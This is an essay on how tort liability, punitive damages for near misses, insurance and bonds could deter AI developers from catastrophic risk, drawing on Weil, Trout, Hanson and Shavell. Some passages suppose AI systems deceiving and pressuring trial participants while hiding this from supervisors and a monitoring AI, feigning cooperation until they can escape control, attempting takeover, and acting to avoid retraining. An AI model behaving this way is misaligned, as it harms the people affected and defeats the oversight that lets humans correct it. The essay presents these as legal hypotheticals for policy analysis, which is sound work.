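Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, asked in 2025 whether developers could pay an unexpected liability of $20 billion. He chose that sum because it was about the most that commercial insurers could cover, not as an estimate of how much harm AI could do. He was therefore testing whether compulsory insurance would make much difference to what developers could pay.

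Trout thought it very implausible that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would fail the test, and plausible that many start-ups would. OpenAI was unlikely to have $20 billion in cash. It might have raised the money, but frightened investors might have tried to sell out and pushed it into bankruptcy. Trout thought xAI was less likely to fail the test than its low revenue suggested, because it controlled a large supercomputer and had the backing of Elon Musk, whose fortune was then about $374 billion. Musk's backing did not guarantee that victims would be paid, however, because limited liability would have let him decline to pay. SpaceX now owns xAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and this may give xAI more assets to draw on.

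Trout's figures for Anthropic are also out of date. He listed its value at about $60 billion and its annual revenue at about $2 billion, and called it the start-up most likely to be able to raise more money. It has since raised so much that a $20 billion damages award would take about a tenth of its cash. Trout expected this kind of volatility and predicted that the start-ups would end up either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all.

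Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that competition, overconfidence and the cost of long-term safety research distort developers' decisions about safety at least as much as a shortage of assets does. He and Weil had earlier treated that shortage as the main problem. Trout now doubts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, or Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

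That seems right for a $20 billion accident at a large developer, but not for larger accidents. At the official value of a life, $20 billion corresponds to about 1,500 deaths, and a company that could easily pay for those might still be unable to pay for 10,000. Trout's thought experiment has the same limit, because holding $80 billion would hardly change what a company stood to lose in a $13.7 trillion disaster.

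### Does a valuable company have enough to lose?

Trout also objects that the standard model counts only a firm's present assets and leaves out future profits and anything else that owners and managers would lose in a bankruptcy. A company worth $1.3 trillion because investors expect large profits has good reason to protect those profits.

For accidents of moderate size, the threat of losing customers and being restricted by regulators can be a stronger incentive than damages. Suppose one of Anthropic's models caused 1,000 deaths, a harm of $13.7 billion. The company could pay that, but if customers left and regulators stopped its models, shareholders could lose many times that amount. Trout gives examples from nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a backlash from the public and regulators hurt profits across the American industry and slowed its growth.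 After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years.

The incentive to spend on safety stops growing once the harm exceeds the company's value. For Anthropic, that happens at about 95,000 deaths, if each is valued at $13.7 million. Under the illustrative formula from the previous section, in which $1 billion of safety spending halves a 10% risk, a company with $1.3 trillion to lose would spend about $10 billion to guard against a disaster that would kill a million people, leaving a risk of 0.9%. Efficient spending would be $36 billion and would cut the risk to 0.3%. If a market crash cut the company's value by 90%, it would spend only $2.6 billion and leave a risk of 2.8%.

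A company worth $1.3 trillion would also have no financial reason to buy a shutdown system that cut a disaster's death toll from a million to 100,000, because its shareholders would lose their whole investment either way. If the disaster had a 1% chance of happening, the system would save society $123 billion on average.

Reputation also has weaknesses when the harm is smaller. One developer's accident would damage its rivals, but the developer has no financial reason to consider their losses. According to Trout, American nuclear operators came to see themselves as hostages of each other and set up a body to inspect one another's plants only after the Three Mile Island accident.

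Companies that fear for their reputations can hide problems as well as fix them. The owner of the damaged plant sued the firm that built the reactor, and embarrassing facts about both companies began to emerge. They settled abruptly, under pressure from other plant owners who wanted to avoid more bad publicity.

Competition can weaken the incentive to protect a reputation. Trout argues that for many start-ups, falling behind rivals is a more pressing danger than a rare disaster. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports this. He says Anthropic's main plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

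Suppose that delaying a model for more testing would add one percentage point to the chance of losing the whole $1.3 trillion to competitors, but would remove a 0.5% chance of a disaster that kills a million people. The delay would cost shareholders $13 billion on average and save them $6.5 billion, so they would prefer to release the model without the delay. Removing the risk of disaster is worth $68.5 billion to society, far more than the delay costs the company.

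The people who run a developer may not think like its shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct against those of shareholders. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board, and the company's founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters but no right to profits. This could lead the company to spend more on safety than its share price alone would justify. Mowshowitz is sceptical, and describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The arrangement also weakens the argument from market value, because a fall in the share price puts less pressure on people who do not depend on shareholders' votes.

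### When a company expects a rescue

All these calculations assume that shareholders bear the loss when a company fails. Economists call it charity hazard when people take less care because they expect the government to bear some of the loss.

Trout thinks this would affect AI developers only if the disaster were large enough to bring an emergency response and the government regarded the industry as too important to lose. He considers the first condition met as long as experts cannot rule out AI-assisted weapons attacks or failures of critical infrastructure. He thinks the second is increasingly likely, because American administrations of both parties have come to treat AI as vital to national security and the economy.

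In the example with a million deaths, suppose shareholders expect a 50% chance that the government would preserve the full value of their shares. They then stand to lose $650 billion on average instead of $1.3 trillion. The company cuts its safety spending from about $10 billion to $7 billion, and the risk rises from 0.9% to 1.2%. The company already had too few assets to pay for the harm, and the possible rescue weakens its incentive further because it now expects to keep part of them.

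A government can help a developer in less obvious ways than bailing it out. It might contain the damage, look after victims at public expense, or offer the developer cheap loans and new contracts. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the companies responsible depended on public emergency services. Trout's brief review suggests that they received little other help, and he acknowledges that the government may eventually have recovered its costs. Such emergency help weakens a company's incentive to be careful only if the company never has to pay for it.

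How much a government rescue weakens the incentive to prevent a catastrophe depends on who benefits. When the US government saved the insurer AIG in 2008, it took nearly 80% of the company in return. If a government paid an AI developer's victims but left the developer's shareholders with nothing, the shareholders would have as much reason to prevent the disaster as they would without a rescue. But lenders would have less reason to monitor the developer if they expected the government to repay them too.

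A developer also cannot be sure that help would come. Trout notes that a disaster might instead provoke harsh regulation, as Three Mile Island did, and that the more likely this is, the less a company can count on a bailout. Anthropic has particular reason for doubt, because President Trump said in February 2026 that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon has designated it a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus also lists nationalisation among its political risks.

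A government could try to remove the hazard by promising never to protect an AI developer's shareholders. Trout doubts that such promises are credible when an industry is critical to the wider economy. If hospitals, banks and the armed forces all relied on one company's models, a government might need to keep that company running after a disaster, despite its promise.

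## Can liability deter a harm that no court would survive to judge?

Lawsuits and government rescues depend on institutions that the worst AI catastrophes would destroy. Weil has therefore proposed making developers pay earlier, after near misses.

### How enforcement disappears

Before a firm pays damages, somebody has to sue it, a court has to decide the case, and the firm has to have money. A firm that is only short of money still pays what it can, but it pays nothing if nobody is left to sue or the courts have stopped working.

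The firm's expected payment is p × q × m, where p is the chance of the disaster, q is the chance that claimants and a working court survive it, and m is the damages or the firm's money, whichever is smaller. For human extinction, q is zero, so the expected payment is zero even if courts switch from negligence to strict liability or multiply the damages by a thousand.

Liability can therefore penalise a firm for making a disaster less severe. Suppose a firm with $100 billion faces a 1% chance of a disaster that would end the legal system, and a safety measure would limit that disaster to $1 trillion of harm. The measure would raise the firm's expected legal bill from zero to $1 billion, because a court would survive to take everything the firm owns. Shareholders may not care about the difference, since they would probably lose the company either way, but they would still get no reward for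 saving the legal system.

Under American law, the damages for extinction might be zero even in theory. Courts mainly compensate bereaved families, so a quick and painless extinction would leave nobody with a loss to claim for. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil doubted that any judge would take this reasoning that far, but he still wanted legislatures to make damages include the value of a life to the person who lost it.

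Enforcement can also fail when the courts survive. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) notes that victims may be unable to collect from a foreign developer with few assets in their country, and that governments can usually refuse to be sued. If a government took over the leading AI companies, the threat of damages would deter much less, because officials respond more to politics than to money.

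Even when a court survives, its judgment may arrive years after the harm, and Ramakrishnan warns that a developer may behave worse while it waits. Suppose a company with $100 billion expects to owe $150 billion for an accident. Its shareholders will get nothing unless it finds more money. If a rushed new model has a 10% chance of earning $200 billion, releasing it gives them a 10% chance of ending up with $150 billion. They would favour the release, which economists call gambling for resurrection, even if the model also had a 5% chance of causing a second disaster.

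### Would developers be careful to save themselves?

The people who run AI companies would die in an extinction along with everyone else, but this doesn't give them all the incentive they need to prevent one. They would lose only their own lives and whatever they care about, which is a tiny part of the total loss.

In the AXRP interview, Weil imagined a project with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of earning $100 billion. At the US government's figure of $13.7 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of about $110 quadrillion, not counting future generations. The expected loss is therefore $110 billion, more than twice the expected profit of $50 billion. The founder's own one-in-a-million chance of death is comparable to the risk of a long drive.

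Suppose the founder owns the whole company and would give up $1 trillion to avoid dying together with everyone they love. If they cared about nothing else, they would cancel the project once the chance of extinction reached 5%. If the developer's profit were the only benefit, society would want to cancel it at a chance of about one in two million. Self-preservation would therefore help deter a developer from knowingly taking an enormous risk, but would do very little to deter smaller risks that are still far too high for everyone else.

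Deterrence also depends on what the founder believes. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when Weil gave the interview, did not believe that AI might cause extinction, and people do not take precautions against a danger they think is imaginary. Others may accept a serious risk because they expect AI to make them rich or to cure diseases that would otherwise kill them.

Fear may have made the leading companies more careful in how they build AI, but it has not stopped them from building it so far. Weil points out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put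 the odds of extinction from AI above 10%.

Competition can weaken the deterrent effect of a developer's own risk of death. Suppose a developer thinks its next system has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that if it holds back, a rival will release a similar system with a 0.9% chance. Holding back then lowers the developer's own risk of death by only a tenth of a percentage point. If it thinks the rival is more careless, with a 2% chance of disaster, going ahead seems to make everyone safer. Two companies can believe this about each other and both go ahead.

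A charge for dangerous releases would weaken this reasoning, because each company would have to pay for the risk it created whatever its rival did. The charge would not help against a rival in a country without one.

### Charging for the catastrophe after a near miss

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposed using punitive damages to collect this charge. If an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for, and the way it failed suggests a risk of uninsurable harm, the court would add damages for that larger risk. Weil still included the idea in a talk at Harvard (2026), and a revised version of the paper is due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027.

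Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part. It hides this from its human supervisors and from a second AI system meant to monitor it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each injured participant would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages.

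Most dangerous systems would probably cause more than one near miss, so courts would need to divide the charge for uninsurable harm among them. Suppose a deployment has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of uninsurable harm, which makes the expected harm $10 billion. If the developer should expect five near misses, each one adds $2 billion to its damages, and it expects to pay $10 billion in all.

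Now suppose the developer could spend $4 billion to halve the chance of the catastrophe without changing the number of near misses. The expected harm would fall to $5 billion, and each near miss would add only $1 billion in damages. The developer would save $5 billion in damages, so it would spend the $4 billion. Ordinary damages would give it no reason to spend it, because it would never pay for the catastrophe itself.

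The size of each award has to depend on how many near misses the developer should have expected, which may differ from how many happened. In the clinical trial, Weil puts the whole $2 billion on a single incident. That is the right amount if the system was certain to cause one such incident. If the chance was only 10%, the developer would pay $2 billion one time in ten, an average of $200 million for a risk of $2 billion. The award would have to be $20 billion for the average payment to match the risk.

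Weil's formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* handles this correctly because it divides the charge by the total compensable harm the developer should have expected. But Weil also suggests that courts could estimate this total from the harm a system has actually done, which would charge developers too little whenever near misses are rare.

### Which near misses should cost the most

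Some accidents provide little evidence about the risk of a catastrophe. If an AI system gives a patient the wrong dose because it misread a number, fixing that error may do nothing to stop a system that deliberately deceives its supervisors. Weil would therefore award higher damages when the precautions that could have prevented the accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

Weil's formula for the punitive damages due to one plaintiff is:

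S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct. C_P is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages and C_T is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected, so C_P / C_T is the plaintiff's share. E_P measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the uninsurable risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of E_P across all the compensable harms.

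Suppose one of the five expected near misses in the earlier example involves deception, with an E_P of 1, and the other four are dosing errors, each with an E_P of 0.25. All five do the same compensable harm. The average E_P is 0.4, so the deception case adds $5 billion and each dosing error adds $1.25 billion, which keeps the total at $10 billion.

The weighting matters because courts will not measure N perfectly. If they charged $2 billion for every near miss and failed to notice whether the uninsurable risk had changed, the developer could save $8 billion by eliminating the four dosing errors and leaving the deception alone. With the weights, eliminating the dosing errors would save only $5 billion. Dealing with the one deception case would save $5 billion instead of $2 billion, so the developer would have a much stronger reason to work on the problem that could lead to a catastrophe.

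Estimating these weights would be hard because it requires knowing how a particular precaution would affect a disaster that has never happened. A court could probably tell that deception deserves a higher weight than a dosing error, but showing that the weight should be four times as high would be much harder.

### Catastrophes that give no warning

Near-miss damages work only if the developer expects near misses, a limitation Weil accepts. If there are 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, courts can charge for harms up to 1,000 times the largest sum that developers and their insurers could pay, but only up to ten times that sum if there are ten.

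The table applies this to a firm with $100 billion that takes a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. It leaves out compensatory damages. The firm should expect to pay $10 billion in every case.

| Near misses expected from the deployment | Near misses per catastrophe | Punitive damages needed for each | What the firm expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000 | $2 billion | $10 billion |
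| 1 | 1,000 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 0.1 | 100 | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| 0.01 | 10 | $1 trillion | $1 billion |

In the last row, the damages for a near miss are ten times what the firm owns. The firm is judgment-proof against the near miss as well as the catastrophe, so nine-tenths of the incentive disappears.

The same thing happens if the catastrophe is too likely. For a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the charge is $110 billion, or $22 billion for each of five near misses. A very rich developer could pay that. For a 1-in-1,000 chance, each near miss would have to cost $22 trillion, which no company could pay. Weil acknowledged in the AXRP interview that at very high risk the punitive award would become too large to collect. Near-miss damages therefore work best for catastrophes that are unlikely and often preceded by smaller incidents.

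It is uncertain whether near misses would precede an AI catastrophe. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, worried that a very capable system would either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. A system with the goal of escaping human control might cooperate until it had high confidence of success, and so produce no near misses.

Weil replied that some dangerous systems would reveal themselves early. One system might care only about finishing a clinical trial and not mind getting caught afterwards. Another might try to take control and fail, perhaps after defrauding people to build resources. A system that expects its developers to retrain it has a reason to act before it is ready, because it might lose its present goals if it waits. Even if a particular system would give no warning, a slightly different version might, and the developer may not know in advance which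 it has built.

These replies make near misses plausible, but they don't establish how many to expect. With ten near misses per catastrophe instead of 1,000, the firm's expected payment in the table falls by 90%.

The scheme can work without any near misses, because a developer that expects to pay for them may fix the danger first. But courts would then never make an award, so developers would find it hard to judge how much a near miss would cost them, and outsiders could not tell whether developers had removed the danger or only its early signs.

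### When firms remove the warning and leave the danger

A developer can reduce near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. It might train a model to stop telling small lies that users notice, but the model might still deceive people when the stakes are high.

Weil's formula gives some protection against this. If the developer in the example cuts the expected number of near misses from five to one but leaves the uninsurable risk unchanged, the remaining near miss should cost $10 billion instead of $2 billion. The expected total is $10 billion either way, so the developer saves only on compensatory damages.

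The protection fails if the developer eliminates the last near miss, because nobody can then sue. Eliminating the first four would save the developer no punitive damages, but eliminating the fifth would save all $10 billion. This gives the developer a strong incentive to eliminate the fifth as well, whether by making the system look safe or by concealing the incident.

Victims might help with the concealment. In the clinical trial, the company could offer the 100 participants $1 billion to settle privately. They would each receive $10 million for injuries worth $100,000, without the risk of losing at trial, and the company would save half the damages.

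Some proposals would make private settlements even more attractive. Weil suggests paying part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety, which would reduce victims' windfalls. But if half of a $2 billion award went to the fund, the victims would get only $1 billion from winning at trial. Both sides would be better off settling for $1.5 billion, and the fund would get nothing. A legislature could prevent this by requiring a court to approve such settlements, or by giving the fund a share of them.

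Ramakrishnan describes a broader problem with safety testing. When a company tests its product, it creates evidence that lawyers can later use to show that the product caused harm and that the company knew of the danger. If a company can owe punitive damages for knowingly taking a risk, it may prefer not to find out about the risk. Makers of toxic chemicals have faced the same incentive for decades. Society relies heavily on AI developers to investigate the risks of their own systems, so their failure to do so could be especially harmful.

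Weil's proposal would reduce this problem by making developers owe punitive damages even if they had not been reckless, but it would not remove it. Weil would base the award on the risk a reasonable person would have estimated from what the developer knew or should have known at the time. A developer that investigated a danger and found it larger than expected would therefore pay more than one that never looked, unless the court decided that the second developer should have looked too.

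Developers can also make their models harder to trace by letting people download them, because victims of a cyberattack may then be unable to prove which model the attackers used. The threat of near-miss damages could therefore push a developer towards this more dangerous kind of release. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law offers a partial check, because a jury could hold that choice against the developer.

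Legislatures could also penalize nondisclosure directly. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages against a developer that harmed someone and failed to discover or disclose the incident, or that had not hired independent experts to investigate such risks. After a catastrophe, officers and directors might personally owe damages if they had not hired those experts. Ramakrishnan still doubts that such changes would be enough. They would make concealment more expensive, but only if somebody eventually uncovered the harm.

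### Putting a number on the danger

A jury would have to decide whether the chance of a catastrophe was one in a thousand, one in a million or something else. For the $10 trillion disaster, the first estimate leads to a total charge of $10 billion and the second to $10 million. Each side would hire its own experts, and experts disagree about the risks from AI by at least a factor of a thousand.

Weil suggests that tests of AI models could help narrow the range. For each way a system might cause a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the system is capable of causing it, and another would estimate the chance that a capable system would do so. If there is a 10% chance that a system could cause the $10 trillion disaster, and a 1% chance that it would if it could, the combined chance is one in a thousand. Adding up the results for all the disasters the experts considered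 gives a minimum estimate, since they may have missed some.

The jury would also know how the system had failed, which regulators do not know when they approve a system. Weil counts this as an advantage of liability, but the jury has to use the evidence carefully. A near miss shows that the system was more dangerous than it seemed, but it also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw it. The jury should use the failure only to work out what the developer ought to have known beforehand. People often find it hard to ignore what they have learned since, so juries may overstate the foreseeable risk.

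Weil also argues, rightly, that any policy to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate of the danger, but some policies need a much less exact estimate. If a $500 million precaution would halve the chance of the $10 trillion disaster, it is worth requiring whenever that chance is above one in 10,000. A regulator can therefore require it without knowing whether the true figure is one in 1,000 or one in 5,000, but a jury needs to know because the damages change fivefold.

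Weil thinks juries do not need to be right every time, provided that their mistakes are not biased in one direction. A developer cares about how much it expects to pay, and awards that are too high would balance those that are too low. But a developer with limited assets may be unable to pay the largest awards in full. Suppose the correct award is $2 billion, and juries award nothing in 99 cases out of 100 and $200 billion in the other. The average award is correct, but a developer with $100 billion can pay only half of the large one. It therefore expects to pay $1 billion per case, half the correct award.

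Trout also objects that near-miss damages would be an unreliable guide for developers. A verdict would come long after the developer had designed the system, and it would depend on which accidents happened and which experts the jury believed. The developer could not learn from a single damages figure which precautions would have reduced it. Under Trout's proposed government fee, developers would know the price before they train a model and could learn how to lower it.

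That is an advantage, and a fee would apply even if no near miss happened. But the people setting it would have to estimate the danger before the system had been used, which Weil thinks nobody can yet do well. A fee based mainly on a model's size would also charge careful and careless developers the same amount. A fee gives developers an earlier and clearer signal than near-miss damages do, but it is based on less evidence and may be wrong.

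The economist Robin Hanson made a similar proposal before Weil, with a formula that leaves less to the jury. "Foom" is a nickname for an AI system that improves itself so quickly that nobody can control it. In Hanson's *Foom Liability*, the damages are (M + H) × F^N, where H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers that the government chooses in advance. N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm:

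- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole property from others.

Suppose M is $10 million and F is 2. If the clinical trial involved three of these signs (agency, deception and poor monitoring), the $10 million of harm would lead to damages of $160 million. All eight would raise the damages to about $5.1 billion. Weil objects that the signs are not equally important and that many are matters of degree, so juries would still have a lot of discretion. Under Hanson's formula, developers would at least know in advance what to avoid, but the damages would not be directly tied to the size of the risk. A legislature could combine the two ideas in a simple formula that roughly matched Weil's,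 although Weil does not think researchers know enough to do this yet.

Like Weil, Hanson would make developers prove that they could pay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, thought the scheme might help if countries enforced it worldwide. A response also titled *foom liability* at first described the idea as almost a ban on advanced AI, but later called it a modest improvement on a ban or a pause.

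### Whether American courts would allow it

Weil expects that victims could rarely prove the malice or recklessness that American courts generally require for punitive damages. Ramakrishnan is more optimistic about some cases, and thinks a developer that defended itself by saying it could not prevent a model's extremely dangerous behaviour would invite punitive damages for releasing the model anyway. Existing law might therefore cover the worst near misses, but not those in which a developer took reasonable care and still created a large risk.

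The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a jury awarded $4,000 in compensation to a man who had bought a repainted car as new, and the Alabama courts allowed $2 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court held that the punitive award was so excessive that it violated BMW's right to due process, partly because the company had no fair notice of such a severe penalty. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

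In Weil's clinical trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. Capping them at nine times the compensation would reduce them from $2 billion to $90 million, less than a twentieth of the expected harm. The developer would then have little reason to worry about the catastrophe.

There is some precedent for larger ratios. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages when the actual harm was only $19,000, and several justices considered how much harm the company's scheme could have done. This supports Weil's argument, since near-miss damages also depend on harm that could have happened. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court limited the potential harm in such calculations to harm the plaintiff could have suffered, and said that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside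 the case. Nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside the case.

A statute would solve part of the problem. State legislatures can remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, and Weil told AXRP that a clear law might also give developers the notice that the Supreme Court wants. But notice may not overcome the objection in *Philip Morris*. A court might accept the award because the developer had a chance to dispute the wider risk at trial, or it might decide that the jury was still punishing the developer for harm to strangers.

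A legislature could avoid that objection by letting the government collect the money as a civil penalty. The penalty would not have to be a multiple of one victim's losses, and the government could act even if the victims had settled. The Constitution's ban on excessive fines would still apply, so a court would have to decide whether a $2 billion penalty was out of proportion to a risk that had not yet led to disaster.

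Legislatures may not want to adopt Weil's proposal. He says that when they change the rules on lawsuits, they almost always make suing harder. Courts are more willing to change the law in either direction, but they have not adopted the argument of Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky that punitive damages should make up for the chance that an injurer escapes liability. Weil's proposal would require courts to go further and award damages for a harm that never happened.

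Weil thinks companies might come to accept near-miss damages if voters start to demand much stricter measures, such as a ban on training more powerful models. A statute would work sooner than a series of court decisions, because developers would know the rule before the first near miss.

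## Does making firms insure or post money make them safer?

Weil and Hanson would both make AI developers prove that they could pay damages. A legislature could do this by requiring firms to own a minimum amount of assets or to hold enough insurance. It could also accept a bond, in which an insurer or bank guarantees to pay if the firm does not. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concluded that requiring insurance works better than requiring minimum assets if insurers can see how careful firms are, but can make firms more dangerous if insurers cannot. Oil wells and fuel tanks provide some evidence that such requirements reduce accidents.

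### What the insurer can see

The firm in the earlier example has $100 billion, and its AI system might do $1 trillion of harm. Without insurance, it spends $2.2 billion on care and leaves a 3.2% risk of an accident. Now suppose the law makes it buy full cover, at a price equal to the average cost of claims.

If the insurer can see how careful the firm is, it will lower the premium whenever the firm reduces the risk. The firm then saves money by taking any precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents, so it spends the efficient $9 billion. The risk falls to 1% and the premium to $10 billion. The firm is then as careful as one that could pay for the accident itself.

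If the insurer cannot tell how careful a firm is, a careful firm pays the same premium as a careless one. The insurer will also pay for all the harm, so the firm has no financial reason to take care and spends nothing on it. The risk rises to 10%, about three times what it was without insurance. An insurer that expected this would charge $100 billion, which is everything the firm owns.

Most of the laws that Shavell examined allow a firm to count its own assets towards the required sum and insure only the rest. An accident would still take all the firm's remaining assets, but the premium has already reduced them. In the example, the firm could pay $37.5 billion for $937.5 billion of cover and keep $62.5 billion. It would then spend $1.5 billion on care and leave a 4% risk. In ordinary moral hazard, a firm takes less care because the policy protects its own money. Here an accident bankrupts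 the firm with or without the policy, and the firm takes less care because paying the premium leaves it with less to lose.

That outcome depends on insurers expecting the firm to take some care. If they expected none, they would charge the full $100 billion, and the firm would have nothing left to lose and so would take no care, as they expected.

Even when insurers cannot see how much care a firm takes, insurance helps by making the firm pay for its risk before it deploys. The uninsured firm deploys whenever it expects to gain more than $5.3 billion, although its deployment costs society about $34 billion. If it has to top up its own assets with insurance, it deploys only when it expects to gain at least $41.5 billion, which is what the deployment would then cost society.

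Suppose society gains whatever the firm gains. The requirement would prevent a deployment worth $20 billion and save society about $14 billion. But if the deployment were worth $60 billion, the firm would go ahead with or without the requirement, and its lower level of care would cost society about $8 billion. The table compares the possibilities for this firm, in billions of dollars.

| Requirement | Spending on care | Chance of accident | Gain needed to deploy | Cost to society |
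|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 3.2% | 5.3 | 34 |
| Full cover, insurer sees care | 9 | 1% | 19 | 19 |
| Insurance tops up assets, insurer cannot see care | 1.5 | 4% | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| Full cover, insurer cannot see care | 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 |

Shavell also mentions the opposite policy, banning liability insurance. Someone who dislikes risk may want insurance even though they could not pay for the whole harm, and may take more care if they cannot buy it. A ban might make a founder whose fortune is in one company more careful, but it would not change the behavior of a risk-neutral firm, which would not buy insurance voluntarily anyway.

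### When minimum assets keep out the wrong firms

A minimum-asset rule makes an industry safer by keeping out the poorest firms, which would take the least care and have the least reason to avoid a dangerous business. It does not change how much care firms take if they meet it.

The rule can also keep out firms that ought to operate. Suppose the law required developers to own at least $250 billion. The firm with $100 billion could not deploy its system, and society would avoid $34 billion in costs. That would be a good result if the deployment were worth $20 billion. If it were worth $50 billion, society would be better off letting the firm deploy, even though the firm is too careless.

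In Shavell's model, a minimum asset requirement can be worthwhile only if the average gain among all potential entrants is less than the expected harm from an entrant who takes no care, which is $100 billion in the example. Shavell assumed that rich and poor entrants gain the same on average. The case for a minimum is stronger if the poorest developers tend to have the least useful products.

The best minimum requirement in the model is always below the full harm. For example, a firm with $990 billion has almost the right incentives for a trillion-dollar accident, so keeping it out would prevent very few bad deployments and lose society all its good ones.

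That conclusion depends on what kind of care firms can take. Shavell considered precautions that make accidents less likely, while Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, considered ones that make accidents smaller and found that it can be best to keep out everyone who could not pay in full. The shutdown system for AI agents would make accidents smaller, and companies with too few assets skip it entirely.

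If insurers can observe how careful a firm is, compulsory insurance keeps out fewer useful firms than a minimum asset requirement does. A firm needs only enough money for the premium, $10 billion in the example, and the insurer also makes it take care. Shavell proved that in this case the best insurance requirement is always better than the best minimum asset requirement.

If insurers cannot see how careful their policyholders are, either policy may be better. Shavell gives an example in which spending $2.49 cuts the chance of a $100 accident from 15% to 10%. A person with $50 takes the precaution because it reduces their expected loss by $2.50. If the law made them buy insurance at a premium of almost $4, the precaution would save them only about $2.30, so they would stop taking it. Shavell chose the numbers to make the result close, but the example shows how a fairly small premium can change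 a decision about safety.

Unlike the individuals in this model, firms can borrow to pay for insurance. If a developer with $5 billion had a deployment that would earn $50 billion, a lender could advance the $10 billion premium in return for a share of the earnings. An insurance requirement would then keep out only firms whose projects were not worth their risk. Borrowing would not help a developer whose product mainly benefits people who do not pay for it, such as a free tool for medical research, because those benefits would not produce earnings to repay the lender.

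Shavell also thinks such requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm endangers only its own customers, because customers who understand the danger will pay less for the product. The case for requiring firms to prove they can pay is therefore strongest for AI systems that could hurt people who aren't the firm's customers.

### Bonds for Texas oil wells

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner must seal, or "plug," it to keep it from polluting groundwater or leaking methane. According to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, this typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000. A small company can sell the oil, go bankrupt and leave an orphan well for the state to plug.

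In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring all oil and gas producers to post bonds. The rule took effect in March 2002, and each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. The state had already assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose when to comply. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this timing to measure the bonds' effects.

Boomhower's online appendix, which covers 10,489 producers, shows that 28% of the smallest fifth went out of business in the first year of the rule, compared with 10% to 17% in each of the previous four years. Among the largest fifth, 7% went out of business, the same as the year before. Companies in the smallest four-fifths also cut their output by about 5% when they became bonded.

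Environmental damage fell after the rule. The number of orphan wells left by departing companies dropped from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrollably during drilling, fell by about 69% relative to the amount of drilling.

Part of the improvement came from replacing careless operators. In the first year, about 16% of the smaller companies' leases passed to another operator, compared with 9% in the surrounding years. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers based premiums on each driller's safety record and ability to cover environmental costs, and that small drillers with the worst records left the industry. Shavell's theory predicts this if insurers can at least tell safe companies from dangerous ones.

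The evidence is stronger for orphan wells than for blowouts. Half of the blowout records lack the permit number needed to match them reliably to a company, so Boomhower could measure only the statewide rate. The decline may therefore not have happened mainly at small companies that had just become bonded. Boomhower also counted violations and blowouts from June 2001, when the legislature passed the law, nine months before any company needed a bond. Companies may have prepared early, but something else may have caused part of the decline.

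Boomhower looked for other explanations. Other changes to Texas's oil and gas rules in those years were mostly procedural. Neighbouring Louisiana, which did not introduce the bonds, had no similar jump in companies leaving the industry. When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts was still 51%, down from 66%. But Louisiana has fewer and somewhat larger producers, so it is an imperfect guide to what would have happened in Texas without the bonds.

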